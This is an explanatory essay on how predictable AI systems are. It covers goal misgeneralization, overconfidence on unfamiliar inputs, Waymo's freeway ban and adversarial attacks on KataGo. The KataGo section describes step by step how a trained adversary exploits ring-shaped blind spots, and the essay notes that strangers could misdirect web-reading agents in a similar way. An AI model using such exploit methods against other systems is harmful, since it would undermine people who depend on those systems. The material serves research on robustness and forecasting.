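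In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, but a program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often on the way. A developer who looked only at the agent's score could miss the problem. The team was promoting its company's remedy, which raised the figure to 71.70% with one piece of human guidance about which of two candidate goals was correct.

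Langosco and colleagues found that a simpler remedy, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels, greatly reduced the failure. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But these remedies require a developer to notice that the coin is always at the right-hand end. And in a maze game, the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the researchers varied the reward's position over quite a large area.

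In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing about the reward implied that colour would matter more than shape, so a developer could predict that the agent's behaviour was ambiguous, but not which object it would choose.

These agents were small networks trained on only one game. An agent built on a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about coins and games, and might infer the intended target. CoinRun therefore shows that reward alone can leave the intended target ambiguous, but it provides little evidence of how often current agents pursue the wrong one.

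### Confidence far from the training data

Neural networks do not always become less confident when an input is unfamiliar, which makes such inputs more dangerous. A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and it can be confident about an input that is far from any boundary even if the input is also far from all the training examples. An ordinary classifier also cannot output "none of these", because the probabilities it assigns to the known classes must add up to one.

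Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this problem is severe for a very common type of network. Its units output zero if their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each one. Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Eventually it stays in one region, where the score for class k is

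f_k(αx) = α(v_k·x) + a_k,

with v_k and a_k fixed. The lead of the top class over each of the others therefore grows roughly in proportion to α. The network converts scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their total. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. In almost every direction, confidence approaches 100% as the input moves further from anything the network has seen.

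Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. But networks have a similar problem with images. Salvatore and colleagues adjusted static until networks classified it as a cat with high confidence.

### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Those inputs are either extremely large or the product of a search. Kang and colleagues looked at more ordinary unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photographs, sketches and skin images from another country, and found nearly the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to move towards a constant that developers can calculate in advance. It is the best answer a network could give without looking at the input:

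c* = the value of c that minimises the average of loss(c, yᵢ) over the training answers yᵢ.

For a classifier, c* is the frequency of each class in training. With ten equally common classes, the network's predicted probabilities drift towards 10% each, which is appropriately uncertain. The pattern held across eight image and text datasets.

Kang and colleagues also offered an explanation. Each layer computes Wh + b, where h is the previous layer's output. Training shapes the weights W to respond to patterns common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs contain fewer of these patterns, so Wh shrinks from layer to layer until the constants b mostly determine the output. Their measurements supported this explanation, and the output from the constants alone was close to c*.

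This also helps reconcile the result with the theorem. Blurring an image weakens the patterns the weights respond to, while multiplying an input by a large number or running an adversarial search strengthens them. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial images of digits produced outputs further from the constant than ordinary digits did.

Developers can use the drift by choosing what the network drifts towards. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible choice: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so declining is the best choice when the network can get no information from the image. As the images became noisier, the system declined more often, while an ordinary classifier never declined.

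The drift is only a tendency. When the researchers added speckled noise to faces, a network that estimated people's ages moved away from the constant and guessed higher ages as the noise increased. They suspect it had learned a shortcut, treating rough texture as wrinkles. Their evidence from product reviews is also weaker than their other supporting cases, because they kept only unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, which probably selects unsure answers anyway. They could not predict which shifts would produce the drift.

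### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is designed to flag inputs of a kind that was absent or very rare in training, so that the system can decline to answer or request human help. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that a detector typically computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the network's highest class probability. This often works surprisingly well, partly because the network's predictions drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs.

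A network can fail by being confident about an unfamiliar input, and Hein and colleagues point out that rescaling the probabilities afterwards doesn't solve this. They instead changed the training so that half the examples were noise images. For each noise image, they searched for the nearby version that made the network most confident, and penalised high confidence on that version. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, with about the same error on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this stops confidence from approaching 100% far from the data.

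A detector can also give mostly false warnings because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of ordinary inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 unfamiliar ones and about 5,000 ordinary ones. Fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct, and a car that stopped at every warning could hardly drive.

An input's unfamiliarity also doesn't reliably show whether the network will get it wrong. Kang and colleagues note that a network can do well on a set of inputs that is easy to distinguish from the training data as a whole, such as a set containing only one kind of training image. Conversely, a detector would have no basis for flagging the scan with the shadow, even if the network misreads it, because only the frequency of the disease has changed.

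### Accuracy under shift is often predictable

Developers may not need to know how a network will handle each input if they can predict its overall accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 classifiers, from deep networks to much simpler methods, on both familiar and shifted data. They plotted accuracy on the shifted data against accuracy on the familiar data, rescaling both axes by Φ⁻¹, the bell-curve function used in certified robustness. For many shifts, the points lay very close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was 0.997 for a new collection of images made to resemble CIFAR-10, 0.990 for images with artificial fog and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data changed both accuracies, but the network stayed close to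 the line.

Miller and colleagues suggest why this might happen. Suppose the examples of two classes form two bell-shaped clouds, and the shift multiplies the distance between them by a and their width by g. It may also displace them in a random direction, which makes little difference when there are many dimensions, for the same reason that random noise rarely finds an adversarial example. Then, for a linear classifier,

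Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (a/g) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

If a/g is 0.7, a classifier that scores 90% on familiar data will score about 81.5% on the new data, and one that scores 95% will score about 87.5%. These drops in accuracy are predictable, but the formula does not hold if someone who knows the classifier chooses the direction of the displacement.

Some natural shifts also break the pattern. Networks that found tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, the level of guessing, and 95% on images from a new hospital. For CIFAR-10 images with plain random noise, R² was only 0.44. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so networks with better ordinary scores do worse after the shift.

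The seeds experiment is compatible with these straight lines because the two studies compared different ranges of accuracy. Miller and colleagues compared classifiers of widely differing accuracy, and a spread of two or three points hardly affects a line drawn across such a range. D'Amour and colleagues compared networks with almost the same accuracy, so that spread was the only variation to explain. A developer can therefore expect a network with a much higher ordinary score to do better on shifted data too, but can't use ordinary scores to choose between two networks that score almost the same.

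Drawing the line also requires correct answers for some of the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes measuring how often pairs of networks agree instead, which needs no correct answers. Either way, the result is an average that doesn't show which inputs will cause failures.

### Waymo's cars on the freeway

A system can perform excellently on average and still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation. In September 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo reported that over 271 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025.

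These are Waymo's own figures, but an independent study by IIHS, an insurer-funded road safety institute, supports them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, Hughes (2026) objects that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. This gives reason to doubt the exact percentage, but the difference is large.

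On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated incidents in work zones and a video of a car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

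The crash record and the ban are compatible. Closures make up a small part of all driving, and entering one counts in the injury statistics only if someone is hurt. Waymo's cars also share their software, so a weakness in one is likely to affect all of them, whereas human drivers tend to make different mistakes. The news reports do not establish which part of the system failed, or whether the cause was a shortcut, an underspecified network or something outside the networks.

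By November, this was also not a blind spot, strictly speaking. Incidents in work zones had already recurred, and Potter notes that the company had paused freeway rides once before in 2026 over safety problems. Once developers know what kind of situation causes failures, they can test it directly, but they get little evidence from rare situations. If cars passed 100 closures without an error, developers could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 3%, and only if later closures resembled those 100.

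## Weaknesses in game-playing systems stronger than any human

The board game Go is a good test of whether more skill would fix problems like the trouble Waymo's cars have with road closures. Programs have played Go better than any person since about 2017, and researchers have searched hard for ways to make them lose.

### Average and worst-case competence

Average-case competence is how well a system does across the situations it normally meets. Worst-case competence is how well it does in whichever situation suits it least. For a program π that plays a two-player game, let w(π, o) be the probability that it beats opponent o. Its average-case competence is the mean of w(π, o) over its usual opponents, and its worst-case competence is

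min over all possible opponents o of w(π, o).

If the players draw lots for who starts, a program's lowest win rate against any opponent, min w, can't be above 1/2, because one possible opponent is a copy of the program itself. A perfect player would reach 1/2. A program's exploitability is the amount by which it falls short, 1/2 − min w. Nobody can calculate this for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, but any opponent that wins more than half its games against the program gives a lower limit. If an opponent wins 97% of its games, the program's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

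### AlphaGo's lost game

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program made by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. The match is best known for AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which went against centuries of conventional wisdom, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Lee won the fourth game, in which AlphaGo responded badly to his move 78, an unexpected wedge in the centre of the board.

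Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo made the mistake at move 79 but only "realised" this at around move 87. He then explained that "realised" referred to the output of the value network, the part of AlphaGo that estimates its chance of winning. The estimate was about 70% at move 79 and plunged at move 87, so AlphaGo was in trouble for eight moves while its estimated chance of winning was still high.

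DeepMind also reported that AlphaGo had given Lee's move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, which probably helps explain the mistake. AlphaGo looked ahead mainly along moves that another network, the policy network, rated as likely, so it would have spent little of its search on this one.

AlphaGo's one loss in five games against Lee Sedol in 2016 is weak evidence of a lasting flaw. The program was not far above Lee's level, and a year later a successor beat it 100 games to 0. If it lost because it lacked skill, stronger programs should not have the same weakness.

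### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program, first published in 2019, with much the same design as AlphaGo's successors. It learns by playing against itself (self-play), adjusting its networks to predict the winner and to choose the moves its search rated best. It is reasonable to expect self-play to remove weaknesses, because a program that has one should lose games to copies of itself until it corrects the flaw. Theorists have proved that idealised versions of self-play lead to a strategy no opponent can exploit.

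In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary started with random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run that network on any position but could not read the network's parameters, and in the games themselves it could only place stones or pass. Because it would have learned little from losing every game, the researchers started it against an early version of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it on to stronger versions and then to versions that searched further ahead.

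The first adversary won by something close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

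They trained a second adversary in the same way against this patched version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It found a much more serious weakness, which did not depend on passing. The table gives this adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo. A visit is roughly one position KataGo examines in its search before a move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
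|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, while the adversary used 600 visits throughout. More search helps KataGo, but it still lost most of its games after a 2,400-fold increase. KataGo played only 50 games at 10 million visits, so its true loss rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

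The adversary beats KataGo, a program that beats every professional, but it loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness rather than playing better. More training made KataGo stronger overall but also more vulnerable to this attack. An adversary that beat the newest version also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier and weaker one.

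### Rings of stones

The adversary builds a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group in time. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The misjudgement resembles AlphaGo's, but here an opponent can cause it almost at will.

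David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the weakness came from the program's convolutional network, whose small filters combine information only from neighbouring points. To evaluate the safety of a long group of stones, the network has to pass information about nearby empty points along the group from layer to layer. In a ring, that information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same empty points two or three times and greatly overestimate the group's safety. Large rings are rare in self-play, so learning a better method would hardly improve the program's results in training.

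CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* describes the adversary's strategy as simple enough that a person can learn it and win unaided. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that lead would practically never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

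A match in July 2026 gives a sense of how large this advantage is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest player, took on KataGo with two free stones, worth about 17 points. He had five hours for each game and KataGo had 20 seconds for each move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly but won the other two, according to 천 (2026) in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*. He seems to have won by playing well, keeping the position simple and protecting his lead. Shin needed a two-stone start, while someone who knew about the rings could beat KataGo after giving it nine, though the comparison is rough because the versions of KataGo and the time limits were different.

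### Attempts to repair the weakness

Once developers know about a weakness like this, they can train against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried the simplest defence, a form of adversarial training. They started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. But after researchers trained that adversary further, it started winning again with slightly different rings. Another adversary learned a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

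For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo nearly always beat the adversaries it had trained against, as long as it searched a little. It still often lost to the ninth adversary, which was trained after KataGo's last round of training, and to others that the researchers trained separately.

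The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the design used in language models. A transformer can pass information directly between distant parts of the board, so the change should have helped a great deal if Wu's explanation were complete. The new program played at about the level of top professionals, but it also lost to ring attacks.

| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate (defender's visits per move) | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defender's |
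|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, May 2023 | Ring | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| The same, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| The same, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| The same, May 2024 | Ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, ninth adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, new adversary | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
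| Transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The defences helped somewhat. Most of these win rates are well below the first ring adversary's 97%, and one of the attacks on the arms-race program almost stopped working when the program searched further. The weakness also became harder for people to exploit. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, includes a game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network by hand, but that network was using a single visit, and according to the site, the method requires more precision as the search gets deeper. The transformer's result is not as bad as it looks, because its developers trained it only briefly and the attacker had used several times as much computation.

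The arms race also left the program weaker than the version of KataGo it started from. With equal search, it won only about a third of their games. Even after this training, it made mistakes that an amateur would almost always avoid.

It is unclear whether anyone has closed the gap since then. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that it was more robust than an ordinary network but still vulnerable to ring positions. KataGo began switching its self-play to transformers in August 2026, according to updates on its training site, which describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient but do not mention rings. No one seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary. The 2024 result is a reason to doubt that adopting transformers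 is enough by itself, but KataGo's new networks have had far more training, and Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

### What carries over to other systems

The KataGo experiments show that high capability does not by itself remove blind spots, since KataGo had them despite being superhuman by a wide margin. The evidence is mixed on how common or serious such blind spots are in other systems.

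Go should be one of the easiest settings in which to remove blind spots. The rules never change, an opponent has only a few hundred legal moves at any point, and a program can practise as much as its developers can afford. Playing well and resisting attack also don't conflict in principle, because a perfect player would do both. With images, by contrast, a network may have to give up useful information to become robust. Tseng and colleagues tried to fix a well-understood weakness and failed, so developers of systems that work in messier conditions should not expect simple repairs to succeed.

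The researchers could play against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they liked. Most systems do not face an opponent like that. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before this work, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the rings. A blind spot that ordinary use almost never reaches may cause almost no failures if nobody gains from looking for it. Such a blind spot matters much more for an agent that reads web pages written by strangers, some of whom want to misdirect it. Only one of them has to do the search, which takes a lot of computation, since others can copy the result, as Pelrine did. The attack also worked on FineArt, a program whose code is not public.

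Self-play may also be unusually prone to this problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the strategies that would expose its mistakes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs could be more vulnerable than other systems. Some training methods use many different opponents or aim more directly for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and one of these methods has produced programs that beat professional poker players. Such methods might do better, but neither team tested them on Go.

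*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found weaknesses in self-play programs for small poker games and several other games. An attacker took away some of the program's legal moves, and choosing which moves to remove did more damage than removing them at random. In one family of poker games, this advantage grew from 2.2 times to 4.8 times as the games became more complex. This is weaker evidence than the Go results, because an attacker who removes the other side's moves is partly changing the game, whereas KataGo lost under the normal rules.

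The discovery of the ring weakness made later failures much easier to predict. Nothing in KataGo's ordinary results had pointed to it, but most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found later were variations on the same idea. By 2024 a developer could have forecast that a new Go program trained by self-play would probably mishandle large rings, but would not have known which shape of ring would beat it or how to train the weakness away.

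## What it means to predict a system, and the argument that this gets harder

A Go program with a known weakness for rings may count as predictable if its developer only needs to know that some ring will beat it, but not if the developer needs to know exactly which one. Policy debates have often left open which kind of knowledge is required. *Mystery Machines* (2020), an announcement from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said there was still "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (2022), Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", whether the outcome is correct or not. That is a good start, but the answer depends on who is asking, what they know and which part of the system's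 behaviour they mean.

### Who is predicting, and with what

A system's predictability is how accurately someone can forecast its behaviour. It depends on who is forecasting, which feature of the behaviour they are forecasting, and what information they have. It also depends on computing time, because information is useless to someone who can't process it in time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain the opponent's plans, and an observer with unlimited computing power could read them, but a real observer without the key learns almost nothing.

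A computer's "random" numbers are a similar case. A fixed rule generates them from a short starting number, the seed, so anyone who has the seed can calculate all of them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that without the seed, the output of a strong generator looks truly random to any observer with a realistic amount of computing power.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns this into a formula. The unpredictability of a system is

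min over forecasting methods p̂ in F_b of the average of S(p̂(V | H), v).

Here H is the history the observer knows, V is the outcome to forecast, v is what actually happens, and S is a penalty for inaccuracy. F_b is the set of methods that someone with budget b could use. Because of the minimum, the formula describes the best forecast available on that budget, and an actual developer may do worse. In the paper, V measures the quality of the result, such as its correctness or safety. It doesn't cover everything a system does, because people use AI partly to get outputs they could not have produced themselves.

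A developer can run a copy of a network to learn its answer to a known input, but this doesn't help if nobody knows the input yet, or if an agent's actions affect a website or a customer that the developer can't copy.

### What the forecast is about, and when

The features a developer might forecast differ greatly in difficulty. The table uses an agent that repairs software as an example.

| Feature | Question | What a forecast needs |
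|---|---|---|
| Average performance | What share of bugs will it fix? | Tests that resemble real use |
| Rate of a kind of behaviour | How often will it delete a file without permission? | Enough tests to catch a rare event |
| Single action | What command will it run next? | The exact state of the task, and often a copy of the agent |
| Final outcome | Will it fix this bug? | A sense of how hard the bug is for this agent |
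| Worst case | What is the most harmful thing it would do on any input? | A proof, or a very thorough search |

The best prediction anyone can make for one throw of a fair die is a one in six chance for each face, but the rate of sixes over many throws is predictable. In 6,000 throws, the number of sixes will be within 60 of 1,000 about 95% of the time. Similarly, a casual player facing a strong chess engine can't guess most of its moves but can be almost certain of losing. Researchers call this combination of unpredictable moves and a predictable outcome Vingean uncertainty.

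The rate of a rare behaviour is hard to forecast. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of never seeing it. Over a million tasks after release, the agent will do it about 100 times.

Later forecasts can draw on more information but leave less time to act, which was Wiener's worry about fast machines. Before training, a developer knows the planned size, data and computing power but has no system to test. Before release, the developer can test the finished system but has to guess what people will ask of it. During use, the actual input is available, and a monitor may see a proposed action before it takes effect. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that judging an output after seeing it is easier than anticipating it.

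### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a developer gives an agent a 90% chance of completing one task, 60% for another and 20% for a third. The agent completes the first and fails the other two. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the squared errors are

(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04.

Their average, about 0.137, is the Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 1, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

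The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by stating something they did not believe. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so an honest forecast has the lowest, and so best, average score. If p is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, 0.5 scores 0.25 and 1 scores 0.30. The squaring is essential because, as Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, plain differences would reward extreme forecasts. In the same example, an honest forecaster would average 0.42 and one who falsely claimed certainty would average 0.30.

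The other term, p(1 − p), is what remains when the forecaster makes the best use of the available information. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, no amount of computing power will get the score below 0.21. For most systems, though, more information helps. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment on forecasting whether AI agents would succeed at navigation tasks. Predicting success every time scored 0.453, and stating the overall success rate every time scored 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate brought the score down to 0.176. A model that was also given the size, distance and position of the reward scored 0.154. The agents and tasks were the same throughout, and only the observer's information and method changed.

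A low score can be misleading when the outcome is nearly always the same. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, a developer who always says 99% will score 0.0099 and have no idea which tasks will fail. Kolassa shows how to separate these things:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall rate. Resolution measures how well the forecasts distinguish likely cases from unlikely ones. In an example with 64 forecasts, uncertainty is 0.249, resolution is 0.061 and calibration error is 0.012. Subtracting resolution from uncertainty and adding calibration error gives a score of about 0.20. The developer who always says 99% has no calibration error but also no resolution, so a good score means little without a comparison to that constant forecast.

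### Properties that people confuse with predictability

People can accurately forecast the rates of random events, such as how often a die lands on six. A system with no randomness can still be hard to predict. For example, a chess engine may play exactly the same way every time and still surprise everyone who doesn't have a copy of it.

A system is opaque if people can't follow how it works. KataGo's parameters mean nothing to a reader, but any amateur can predict the result of an ordinary game against it. Conversely, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* considers a classifier that gives every input the same label. Everyone understands it and knows what it will output, but predicting when it will be wrong requires solving the original classification problem.

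People can also feel able to predict a system when they cannot. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) tested this with 200 people and a program that classified the sentiment of texts. Explanations of the program's outputs changed how predictable people felt it was, but not how accurately they predicted it. Adding randomness made their predictions less accurate without making the program feel less predictable. The participants were members of the public rather than developers, but the result is a good reason to score forecasts instead of relying on impressions.

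Engineers have traditionally judged machines and weapons by their reliability (Wallach, *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, 2016). Reliability concerns how often a system fails, and *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates it from predictability because failures can be predictable. Two driving systems could do equally well on average, but one might fail mainly on winding roads, which its passengers can avoid, while the other fails without any pattern, so its passengers can only accept the risk or stay at home. The terminology isn't settled. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), treats reliability and predictability under separate headings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts predictability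 as one part of reliability and measures it by whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success.

Predicting a system's failures can help developers avoid many of them. In one test, a small separate model predicted which data-formatting tasks GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would get wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that refusing the tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

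Predictability is different from alignment and controllability. An aligned system does what its owner wants. A thermostat wired backwards is predictable but not aligned, because it always heats a room that is already warm. A system is controllable if people can stop or correct it. A gunner can calculate where a shell will land but can't stop or redirect it after firing. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can switch it off without knowing where it was about to go. Prediction still helps with control, since people need to know when to step in.

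### The argument in six premises

Different writers have argued for different parts of the case that prediction gets harder. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Blind spots persist as systems become more capable.
2. A more able system finds actions that its developers would not have found.
3. Greater autonomy takes a system into situations unlike its tests.
4. Training produces dispositions, or lasting tendencies to behave in certain ways, that nobody chose.
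5. Longer tasks let small variations add up.
6. Forecasting methods do not improve fast enough to compensate.

Therefore, developers become less able to predict autonomous systems as those systems become more capable.

Premises 1 to 5 are separate reasons, so the argument can still hold if one or two of them are wrong. But it fails without the premise about forecasting methods, because better methods could offset all the others.

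The persistence of blind spots is not quite enough to show that prediction gets harder. If blind spots are as common in strong systems as in weak ones, prediction is only as hard as before. Their persistence supports that conclusion better if a stronger system's ordinary errors disappear and leave mainly the failures that tests miss, or if people use stronger systems in many more situations. Searches of equal effort that kept finding failures in each new generation would be evidence that blind spots persist. A steep rise in the effort needed to find a failure would be evidence against this, provided that the searchers had adapted their methods to the new systems.

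**Unforeseen actions.** The argument's premise is that an agent's individual actions become harder to predict as the agent becomes more capable. To test this, experts would have to write down an agent's next action before the agent takes it. If their predictions became less accurate as agents improved, that would be good evidence for the premise. But their predictions could also become more accurate, because when a problem has only one good solution, a more capable agent is more likely to choose it. An expert who knows the solution will then predict the strong agent more easily than the weak one. The premise also concerns only single actions, so it implies little about how predictable their results are.

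**Unfamiliar situations.** ISO/IEC define an autonomous system as one that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention or oversight. The premise is almost automatically true under that definition, but people usually call a system autonomous if it merely works without someone approving each step. UNIDIR (2021) argues that autonomous systems will not always perform in the real world as they did in tests, and that some failures will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". This can only refer to individual failures, because saying that failures are inevitable already predicts something about their rate. Researchers could test the premise by comparing failure rates in tests and in real use for agents with more and less freedom. A gap that grew with freedom would support the premise, though the premise would matter much less if developers could close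 the gap by building tests from records of real use.

Nobody chose the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, but examples from such small networks don't show that the problem grows with capability. To judge whether it does, one would want to know whether training a model for one purpose changes its behaviour elsewhere more often when the model is more capable, and whether developers can forecast those changes from the training data. If an unchosen disposition shows up plainly in tests, developers failed to predict it before training but can still predict it before release.

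Variation can accumulate over a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of departing from the course its developer predicted, it has about a 90% chance of staying on course for 10 steps and a 37% chance for 100. This assumes that departures are independent and permanent. An agent that notices its mistakes may return to the course, or reach the same result another way. Developers could run the same tasks repeatedly to see whether results, and not only the steps, vary more as tasks get longer.

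Xu and colleagues prove that a wider choice of forecasting methods never makes the best available forecast worse. Whether prediction gets harder therefore depends on whether systems become harder to forecast faster than observers' tools improve, and those tools include capable AI models that can do some of the forecasting. Nguyen gives a reason for pessimism, which is that success in AI typically comes from experiments rather than from confirming a prediction. The most direct test would be for developers to record forecasts in advance for successive systems and score them all in the same way. The forecasts would have to concern the same feature at the same stage, since forecasting a new model's average performance well and its next action badly would not show a trend.

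### True of one feature and false of another

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the loss of language models of the time, measured over a broad range of text, fell so regularly with size, data and computing power that developers could forecast it before training, but that particular abilities could appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80% right. Ganguli and colleagues compared the problem to weather forecasting, where single days are harder to predict than seasonal averages.

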